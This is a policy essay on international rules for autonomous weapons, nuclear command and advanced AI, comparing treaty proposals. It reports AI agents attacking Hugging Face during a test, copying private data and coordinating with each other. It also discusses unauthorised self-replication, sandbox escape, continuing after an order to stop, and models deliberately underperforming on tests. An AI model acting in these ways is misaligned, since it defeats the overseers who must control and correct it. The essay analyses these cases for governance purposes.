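An anti-missile gun on a ship that can fire without anyone approving the shot falls under the experts' characterisation, even though its purpose is defensive. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The gun would remain legal under the ICRC's rule because missiles are military by nature, the gun covers a limited area, and the crew can switch it off. It might still misclassify an aircraft, as the Patriot system did in 2003, so the crew would also have to limit when the gun is active.

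The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is narrow, because its list of permitted targets includes tanks and warships, which have people inside them. The wording would ban a weapon that reacts to the presence of a person, or whose stored description represents a person, but a weapon that reacts to the shape of a tank could still kill the crew. This distinction is practical, since software can recognise a tank much more reliably than a combatant, and civilians don't drive tanks. But anyone who thinks a machine should never take a life without a human decision, as the UN and the ICRC suggested in their first appeal, should object to both weapons.

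The ICRC's rule would allow some drones that pick their own targets in a set area and prohibit others. A drone could search an empty stretch of desert for tanks for 20 minutes while someone supervises it. The rule would prohibit it from searching for people, or for pickup trucks, because the trucks are not military by nature.

The experts' text is less strict than the ICRC's rule. The draft that the group took into its last session did not ban weapons that target people, and the group had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The difference would have mattered in July 2026, when a Russian drone looked for propane tanks at a Ukrainian petrol station. Propane tanks are not military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would have made the attack illegal before the drone took off. Under existing law, a court would have to determine whether the tanks served a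 military purpose and what the operators knew about the civilians nearby.

How the operator chooses the target also matters. In den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. The characterisation covers a drone that can choose within a class. It largely matches the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which may have made it easier for the United States to accept.

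Neither text covers a decision aid that recommends targets for a person to approve, as long as the aid cannot attack anything itself. Attackers who use one must still obey the law of war, but neither text's special rules would address a review as superficial as the one the press reported for the Israeli system Lavender. This is probably the largest gap in dealing with bias, since acting on a recommendation that nobody has properly examined can kill the same people an autonomous weapon would.

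The word "capable" closes one loophole, however. On In den Bosch's reading, a drone that can find and attack targets alone counts as autonomous even if an army has set it to require approval first. Otherwise, an army could avoid the rules until it changed the setting.

### Reported use in war

Campaigners and some governments say that armies already use autonomous weapons, but this is hard to prove in individual cases. The same drone can often fly under an operator's control or attack alone, and the wreckage may not show which it did.

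The earliest widely discussed case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other weapons against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had operated autonomously in that attack or killed anybody, though many newspapers described the attack as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

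The strike on the Ukrainian petrol station is better documented. It also shows why armies want autonomy, since a drone that needs no pilot keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. A treaty that requires supervision throughout an attack would remove this advantage, so armies that face heavy jamming will probably resist such a treaty most.

### The Review Conference and the positions of states

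The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They agreed that the experts should develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "develop", as the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

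The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. In 2021 the previous Review Conference asked the experts only to consider proposals and possible measures. In 2023 the members asked for elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block the result in 2028, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a treaty negotiation lasting only one year.

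**Russia** sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. At the preparatory meeting its delegate said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can make it easier to comply with that law, and that each state should decide how it exercises human control. Russia also wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it can block a decision.

**The United States** also opposes a binding treaty and has focused on the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told the experts that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and practical measures that help armies meet them. In March 2026 its delegation reportedly suggested replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care", but other delegations rejected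 this as too weak. An official could show care and good faith when planning an attack and still have no influence over the weapon afterwards.

**European states** differ in their support for a treaty. Austria has led the push for one, and Ireland and Norway worked with Brazil to get negotiations started, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). France and Germany joined a statement in September 2025 that the draft rules were ready to negotiate. Britain did not, which Article 36 criticized in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not say whether the result should be binding.

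China supports further rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2021 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. India and Israel have been among the main opponents of negotiations.

By September 2026, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a report that nearly 100 countries supported negotiations in November. The most support came in October, when 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which is weaker than a call for a binding treaty. A General Assembly resolution also commits a government to little, since it creates no duty to give up a weapon.

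The CCW has only 128 members, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it. They could help negotiate a treaty elsewhere, where no single state could block it. Groups of states took this route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might do so again if the CCW failed (Le Poidevin).

Such a treaty could set clearer rules, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. It might still influence them through their allies and suppliers, as the mine ban did to some extent. However, several European countries recently left the mine ban because they feel threatened by Russia, so a government that signs in peacetime may change its mind when an attack seems likely. Nigeria's defence minister, who supports rules, seemed to recognise this problem when he asked for rules that assure states that restraint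 will not undermine their legitimate security interests (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### Could machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and later articles, he pointed out that a robot does not have to protect itself and does not take revenge for dead friends. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone who might be armed, but a robot can hold its fire until it confirms that the person is armed, even if the delay lets the enemy destroy it.

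Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq admitted unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking civilians. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. He also cited the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's systems had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking jet. Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already expect.

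His proposed safeguard was an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that would check each planned attack against rules taken from the law of war and block any that broke them. This would work well for simple rules, such as a ban on firing at marked hospitals. But the governor relies on the weapon's own description of the scene. If the sensors have classified a wheelchair user as equipment, the governor will apply its rules as if that person were equipment.

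Arkin is right that people may not always recognise targets better than machines, but a lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 2 per cent of 10,000 encounters, or 200 times. If machines halve the error rate but are so cheap that the army uses them in 30,000 encounters, they will wrongly attack civilians 300 times. The machines' errors may also fall mostly on one group, even if the soldiers' errors were more evenly spread.

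The comparison also lacks evidence, because armies do not publish error rates for their soldiers or their machines. The ICRC says that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have caused widespread devastation for civilians and have not led to better outcomes for them. This shows that precise weapons alone do not protect civilians, but commanders who accept many civilian deaths would probably cause them with older weapons too.

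Arkin wanted such weapons used only for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until they could follow the law at least as well as people do. A state that relied on his argument would therefore have to show that its weapons met that standard. The experts' report contains no requirement this strict, as far as its chair and critics have described it.

### Whether existing law is enough

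Even if an autonomous weapon makes few mistakes, its users need law to define what counts as a mistake. Both sides accept that the law of war applies to these weapons, and a state that released an uncontrollable drone swarm over a city would already be violating it. Russia and the United States are right that a treaty that only repeated existing rules would add little.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the rules presuppose human judgement. The rule of proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit. If a weapon decides alone, someone has to set beforehand how much civilian harm destroying a radar would justify, although the radar's value may change within an hour. Armies already estimate civilian deaths with software and set limits in advance, but a commander who plans an air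 strike usually knows which radar the aircraft will hit and why it matters that day.

Attackers must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If a weapon has lost its radio link, they may learn that the target is civilian but be unable to send the weapon new instructions, and it may go on searching for hours.

States do not all have the same written obligations. The most detailed version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. They accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but not necessarily in the same form. Türkiye stressed this when it agreed to the experts' report. Austria warned that, without a common instrument, many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

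The second argument for a treaty concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for choices they could not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. Opponents reply that a commander who launches a weapon is responsible for launching it, and that the state is responsible for what its forces do.

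This reply works for the state but less well for the commander. A state can pay compensation without proof of anyone's intent, but criminal law requires intent, which protects a commander who did not expect the weapon to choose that bus.

Limits on target, place and time would make it easier to hold commanders responsible than a general duty to exercise human judgement would. If the law says that a weapon may search for tanks for 30 minutes within a marked area, prosecutors need to show only that the commander sent it to search for buses, or for three hours. They don't have to establish what the weapon "decided" or what the commander expected it to do. The ICRC's proposals would therefore close part of the gap in responsibility as well as reduce the harm from errors.

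The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law, and armies would find it the hardest of the ICRC's proposals to accept. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since they would have to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Arkin might answer that a future machine could learn to do this. If one did, states could amend the ban. Until then, the ICRC has the stronger case, because the law already protects a soldier who surrenders, and nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can recognise one reliably.

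### Keeping humans in nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the people and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and pass on their orders. The rules for autonomous weapons would hardly apply to it, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons and the main worry about nuclear command is software that advises people.

The most important commitment is a one-sentence statement from 16 November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and does not define human control. It is still valuable because China had not previously made this commitment jointly with the United States, and either government would now contradict its own public position if it planned to automate its launch decision.

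The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the information behind it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a false alarm in 1983, was judging a warning, not deciding whether to launch. A government could replace someone in his position with an AI system, leave the final decision to its president and claim to have kept the commitment. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Critical" is open to some interpretation, but it would be hard to exclude judging whether an attack is real.

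Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a system checks for an attack once a minute and gives a false alarm only once in a million checks. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it will give a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, there will be more than 500 false alarms for every real one. A president who sees only the alarm and the system's apparent record of 999,999 correct checks in a million could easily make the mistake of thinking the attack is probably real. A second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 would reduce this to about one confirmed false alarm for every two real attacks, which is still far from the certainty anyone would want before launching nuclear weapons.

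A second sensor helps much less if the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors, because both readings would then share the model's biases.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. A year later it passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control over these systems. Neither resolution is binding, and the United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear weapons, voted against the second.

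In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what sounded like a much broader understanding. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times also quoted him as saying that both sides agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

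These versions differ widely. "Any military decision" would include a ship's gun choosing which missile to shoot down, while "major military actions" might exclude almost everything smaller than the start of a campaign. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. People launched the drone that hit the Ukrainian petrol station and chose its type of target, so a government could say that humans were involved. None of the versions Bessent gave mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear attack would be a major military action.

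No written statement from either government contains the understanding. The Chinese account of the meeting has only the general sentence about keeping AI under human control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used almost the same words in 1985. This wording expresses a shared fear of nuclear war but does not specify which parts of their warning and command systems governments may automate.

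The two governments could make Bessent's report more useful by publishing an agreed text that covers warning and advice as well as launch. The usual objection that human approval takes too long is weaker for nuclear weapons than for missile defence, because a wrong launch is irreversible and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate even after it has been hit. Leaders who believe a first strike could kill them or destroy their weapons have less time to wait and might be tempted to automate part of the response. A promise of human control will therefore be easier to keep if their forces can survive an attack.

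## Rules for advanced general-purpose AI

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons are debating an agreed list of elements. General-purpose AI has one binding treaty, which has not entered into force, and several proposals from researchers.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, states that join must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect principles such as non-discrimination, privacy, oversight and reliability when they use AI. They must repeatedly assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act on the results. People affected by a decision must get enough information to challenge it and be able to complain to an authority. Each state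 decides whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

These duties fit Robodebt well. A proper risk assessment should have revealed that averaging people's income produces false debts, and recipients would have had a right to information about the method. But Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected the method and the government kept using it, so a right to complain helps only if the government respects the outcome. Australia took part in negotiating the convention but has not signed it.

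The convention covers much less of what the IDAIS scientists worry about. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Hugging Face attack might fall under that exception, because OpenAI's agents copied private data into a public dataset during a test. But OpenAI is a private company, and each state can either apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take other measures with the same purpose. Norway will apply them directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU relies on its AI Act.

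By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. After the fifth ratification, the convention would take more than three months to enter into force.

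Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signatories must refrain from anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before ratifying it. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing and can put off the parliamentary votes and legal changes that ratification may require. Some may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of member states that would monitor the convention. It could not punish anyone, but over time it could settle what the convention's broad principles mean in practice.

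Those principles may matter more than the monitoring. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, an article by legal scholars, argues that they can guide the development of human rights standards. If judges agree, the convention could affect cases about biased software that are brought under other laws.

### Red lines on uses and on behaviours

Red lines are meant to specify what an AI system must never do, which the Council of Europe's convention barely covers. In March 2025, Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council published the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which separates red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave.

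Red lines can restrict how people use AI or how the AI system itself behaves. Governments can enforce red lines on uses, such as the EU's limits on AI video surveillance, as they enforce most laws, by punishing offenders afterwards. Red lines on behaviours apply whatever the user wants. For instance, an agent must not spy on somebody through a webcam, even if this would help with a legitimate request. Punishing a program makes no sense, so these rules have to require developers to build systems that follow them. Red lines on behaviours are more relevant to premise 1, since the people in charge of an out-of-control system did not want it to do what it did.

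According to the World Economic Forum article, the behaviour a red line forbids should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across countries and over time. Complying should also take real engineering, because a rule that developers could meet with a simple filter on the model's output would do little to make systems safer.

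The article acknowledges that not all of its nine examples fully meet these criteria. Whether a chatbot has helped someone build a biological weapon depends on what that person already knew. A ban on breaking into computer systems meets the criteria much better, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would clearly have violated it. The only example that deals with bias, a ban on discriminatory actions whether intentional or not, meets them poorly because countries protect different groups and disagree about what counts as discrimination. Red lines work for acts that are always wrong, so they are a poor tool against most bias, which usually shows up only across many decisions that each look acceptable.

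### A ban on self-replication

One of the most popular proposed red lines would ban AI systems from replicating themselves without authorisation. Negotiators would still have to define a copy, decide who can authorise one and agree on what would prove a violation.

The IDAIS statement from Beijing covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. It has to cover new systems because an agent could otherwise escape the rule by changing a few of the copy's weights. But the rule needs a way to measure similarity. If an agent trains a smaller model that scores 80 per cent as well as the agent does, reasonable people could disagree about whether the agent has replicated.

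Agents also routinely start other agents. An agent working on a large programming task may launch ten more instances of the same model to share the work, which most users would welcome. If each instance counts as a copy, the rule would ban a normal product. But the rule would not cover an agent that uses a stolen password to run itself on someone else's account if only a copy of the model's weights counts.

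The IDAIS scientists require "explicit human approval and assistance", but they don't say whose. A criminal who rents a server for an agent could meet that requirement. Another agent's approval should certainly not count, since one agent joined the attack on Hugging Face after another had posted "GO". Companies also use ordinary software that starts more copies of a model when demand rises, without anyone approving it each time. A workable rule would probably bar an agent from starting a model of similar or greater ability, or getting someone else to start one, unless a named person at the company running the agent has approved the number of copies, their location and their running time in advance.

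The evidence needed to show compliance depends on whether a rule forbids an act or the ability to perform it. The World Economic Forum article says that AI systems must not copy themselves autonomously, while the IDAIS statement says that no system should be able to. Almost any good programming agent can copy a file, so a company could meet the stricter IDAIS rule only by denying the agent access to the model's own file. This rule therefore applies more to the company's security than to the model, and compliance may be easier to check.

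The best evidence that an AI system has copied itself elsewhere is a record of the data that left the company's network. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, which a company that monitors its outgoing traffic should notice. But an agent that runs itself from a stolen account moves almost no data, and an agent based on an open model can download itself from a public website.

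Although tests before release can reveal that a model copies itself, passing them doesn't prove that it never will. A model that made no copies in 300 independent runs could still copy itself in up to about 1 per cent of runs, and a popular agent may carry out a million tasks a day.

With these definitions, the ban on self-replication would be one of the better red lines. It doesn't depend on local culture, and a copy that nobody knows about is obviously dangerous because nobody can shut it down. The ban wouldn't reduce bias, though, since an authorised copy has the same biases as an unauthorised one.

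### Three designs for a treaty

Red lines still need a treaty that specifies when a rule applies, what states must do and who decides. Cass-Beggs, Clare and two colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have proposed licensing AI according to its risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want to halt development before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all intellectual tasks. An intermediate option is to impose limits only once a model has a specified dangerous ability.

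| | Tiered licensing | Capability limits | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Estimated risk to global public safety | A model shows a listed dangerous ability | Training above a set amount of compute, or research towards superintelligence |
| **Duty** | Licence, joint laboratory or ban, depending on the risk | Stop, or add safeguards | Do not train; seek approval for medium-sized training runs |
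| **Institution** | Council, scientific commission, agency, laboratory and adjudicator | Testing bodies, perhaps with one that convenes states | Council led by the United States and China, with a technical body |
| **Exit** | A system moves to a lower tier as safety improves | The limit lifts once safeguards work | The halt ends once superintelligence can be developed safely |

### Licensing by risk

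*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states first sign a general treaty with shared goals and then negotiate protocols on particular problems, as they did with climate change. An early protocol on safety would divide AI systems into four tiers. Systems that pose a negligible risk to global public safety would need no international rules. Those with a manageable risk would need a licence, which might require a safety evaluation by outsiders and enough security to stop hackers stealing the model. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems in the third tier, so that companies would not neglect safety to beat one another. Nobody could develop systems in the fourth tier until someone found a way to make them safe.

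This separates the political question of how much risk people will accept from the technical question of how risky a given system is. The technical side is by far the less developed at present. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods for estimating the risk are at a very early stage, and they recommend using the most cautious reasonable estimate where experts disagree. If estimates for a model range from one in a million to one in a thousand, regulators would use one in a thousand, which could easily move the model up a tier. Developers would then have a good reason to improve the estimates.

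The political question of how much risk to accept is also harder for advanced AI than for other industries. Nuclear regulators typically require each plant's annual chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000. If 20 AI systems each carried that annual risk of a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be almost 10 per cent. People accept the nuclear standard partly because a damaged reactor does not endanger the whole world.

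The objection about vague definitions therefore applies strongly to this design, because "manageable" and "tolerable" have no agreed numbers. A government that wanted its companies to go ahead could always find an expert with a lower estimate of the risk. Licensing also favours companies that can afford evaluators and lawyers. The joint laboratory might reduce their advantage in developing the most powerful systems, but only because the laboratory would have an even larger advantage.

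### Limits triggered by a dangerous ability

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, mentions capability limits as an alternative at the end of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). His examples are limits on AI systems that can autonomously replicate themselves, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Several AI companies already have similar policies, under which they test new models for listed abilities and promise stronger safeguards if they find any.

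In September 2026, 22 national leaders endorsed a call for UN members to consider a body that would bring states together when AI passes certain capability limits, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Requiring states to meet is much weaker than requiring them to stop, but they might accept it sooner.

This design is attractive because it targets dangerous abilities directly. The rule would cover a small model that can hack into banks, but not a huge model that only translates. The limits also wouldn't become outdated as compute thresholds do, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous however little compute it takes to produce.

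But abilities are difficult to define, and Finke notes that no specification yet holds up against developers who try to get around it. A company could train its model to do badly on a known test. Users can also give a model better tools after release that let it do things it couldn't do in the test. States may disagree about which abilities are too useful to restrict, because the same skills that let an agent attack a network help its owner defend one.

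Timing is also a problem, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after they have built it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test this design relies on. The treaty would need rules for the tests themselves, such as requiring a secure sandbox and monitoring from the first day. Otherwise, the limit would take effect only after the damage was done.

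### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could do smaller runs freely. Existing AI would stay in use. The ban might last for decades.

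The cap is low, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model is among the most capable. Some models that are already free to download exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

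Any fixed cap also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, then after five years a model trained at the cap would match one that needs 243 times as much compute today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and states could change the thresholds later. The research ban makes the halt more coherent but also much more intrusive, because governments would tell scientists which ideas they may not pursue.

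The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would reach 10²² in about two weeks, so a small group could avoid the approval process but would struggle to break the ban.

Supporters of licensing disagree with Scher and colleagues mainly about whether careful people could build such systems safely now. A joint laboratory removes the pressure to race, but Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including international laboratories and regulators, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. Cass-Beggs and colleagues allow for this possibility. If AI advanced quickly and control methods did not, their fourth tier would ban the most powerful systems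 even for the joint laboratory, and the two designs would then be quite similar.

The halt has the greatest downside if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, because for as long as it lasts, it gives up whatever better AI could have done for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with costs to industry and financial markets, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the possible leak of secrets to inspectors. They think avoiding even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these sacrifices. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would probably disagree, and as earlier sections showed, the evidence cannot yet settle who is right. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

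A halt could either preserve or erode the advantage of today's leaders. Companies could keep using large models they had already trained, while a newcomer in India or Brazil could not legally train one as capable. The two countries at the head of the council would also decide when everyone else may continue. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks, since other countries could catch up in whatever was still allowed while the United States could not move further ahead. Both effects are plausible, which suggests that Washington and the newcomers would each have reasons to refuse. The general treaty that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose at least offers something in return, with separate protocols on access to AI and on sharing its benefits.

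### When the limits should end

A government will hesitate to accept a limit if it doesn't know how the limit could end. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. Their rules on ending obligations mostly cover members that want to leave early.

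Omitting a withdrawal clause is also risky. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Governments that fear being trapped may refuse to join, or may join and later violate the treaty because they have no lawful way out.

Finke assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. He compares several conditions for raising it, mainly by whether they reflect the actual danger, whether everyone can see that they have been met, and how much freedom they leave states.

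A fixed end date for the limits is the easiest condition to check, but AI does not become safer just because five years have passed. Developers who expect the limits to expire may spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI incidents would not show that the limits can safely end, because the systems in use during the agreement would be weaker than the ones it holds back. Somebody who wants the limits to continue could also cause an incident on purpose, though the temptation to hide incidents is probably stronger, since companies would have a large financial reason not to report them.

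Progress in safety research and in society's readiness comes closest to the real aim, and Finke rates it highest for accuracy, but it is harder to judge. He describes an experiment in which testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none did so on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. If the first result had counted as proof under a treaty, the cap would have been raised too soon.

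According to Finke, Scher and colleagues want three conditions met together before the halt ends: an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. These conditions are demanding, and states that benefit from the halt could prolong it by refusing to join the project.

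Finke proposes postponing the question. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties are a partial model, because states first agreed to study the problem and set binding limits later. Finke would set limits first, because AI develops too fast to leave unrestricted during the research.

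The agreement's weak point is deadlock among its members. If deadlock causes it to lapse, a government that wants to race only has to withhold its consent for five years. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase. This would prevent a single state from blocking the move, but states outside the group might not sign the agreement.

He would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time if an outsider began to catch up. Without such an outsider, he would allow no withdrawal. The remaining members would have only four months to prepare for a rival that is no longer bound. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons, required six months' notice. Such clauses have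 a mixed history. The United States used one to leave the treaty on missile defence in 2002, and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 is still in dispute.

### Errors that the designs would miss

All three designs are meant for very capable systems, but most of the harm from error and bias so far has come from simple ones. Knight Capital's router and the Robodebt software needed no training, so they would not have come near a compute threshold or shown a dangerous ability. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list algorithmic bias among the risks of AI, but their safety protocol covers only severe risks to global public safety. A biased program that rejects job applicants would fall into the first tier, which each country may handle as it chooses.

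An early enough halt would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI almost certainly trained the models involved with more than 10²⁴ operations. A halt that began today would leave existing models in use, including any that are misaligned. Licensing might have prevented the attack if the licence had required secure tests.

The treaties leave a gap around AI systems that advise governments in a crisis. A language model that tends to recommend escalation could do enormous harm without being especially capable, so a compute cap might not cover it. The Council of Europe's convention deals with bias but exempts national defence. The experts' text on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention a possible protocol on military AI, which could close the gap, but they do not specify its contents.

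### Duties to find and correct errors

The duties most useful against error are less drastic than a ban and could be part of any of the designs. Testing before release has the widest support, and under the leaders' call of September 2026, independent experts would do it. The IDAIS scientists would require developers to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, using rigorous experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

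The World Economic Forum article suggests certifying systems based on a safety case, which the British defence ministry defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Specifying the use and environment is important for bias, because a system that is safe in one province may fail in the next. It is difficult to make a safety case for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all its uses. A developer could still make separate cases for a hospital and a tax office, and a treaty could require a new case when the system moves to a different use.

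To address bias, states could require developers to measure and publish separate error rates for different groups. Each country could then apply its own discrimination law to the same figures. This would avoid much of the disagreement that makes discrimination a poor red line, because states would not have to agree on how much bias is too much. They would still have to agree on a minimum list of groups to test.

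Incident reports help people outside the company that made the mistake. Anthropic might still not know about its three break-ins if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. In their call, the leaders ask governments to report serious incidents to one another, which would spread such warnings more reliably than voluntary announcements.

A treaty would have to define which incidents companies must report. If it covers only those that kill or injure someone, as California's law largely does for a loss of control, it will exclude the near misses from which engineers learn most. It could instead list events that companies must report even if no harm follows, such as an agent entering a system without permission, getting out of a sandbox or continuing to run after an order to stop. For bias, companies could be required to report when they discover that errors fall mainly on one group. Reports should also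 record the cause. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the total is a poor measure of how often systems fail on their own.

States would also have to avoid judging one another by the number of reports. A company with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one, and if its government suffers for reporting them, monitoring will become less thorough. Aviation authorities often protect people who report honest mistakes for this reason. A treaty could do the same by reserving its penalties for concealed incidents.

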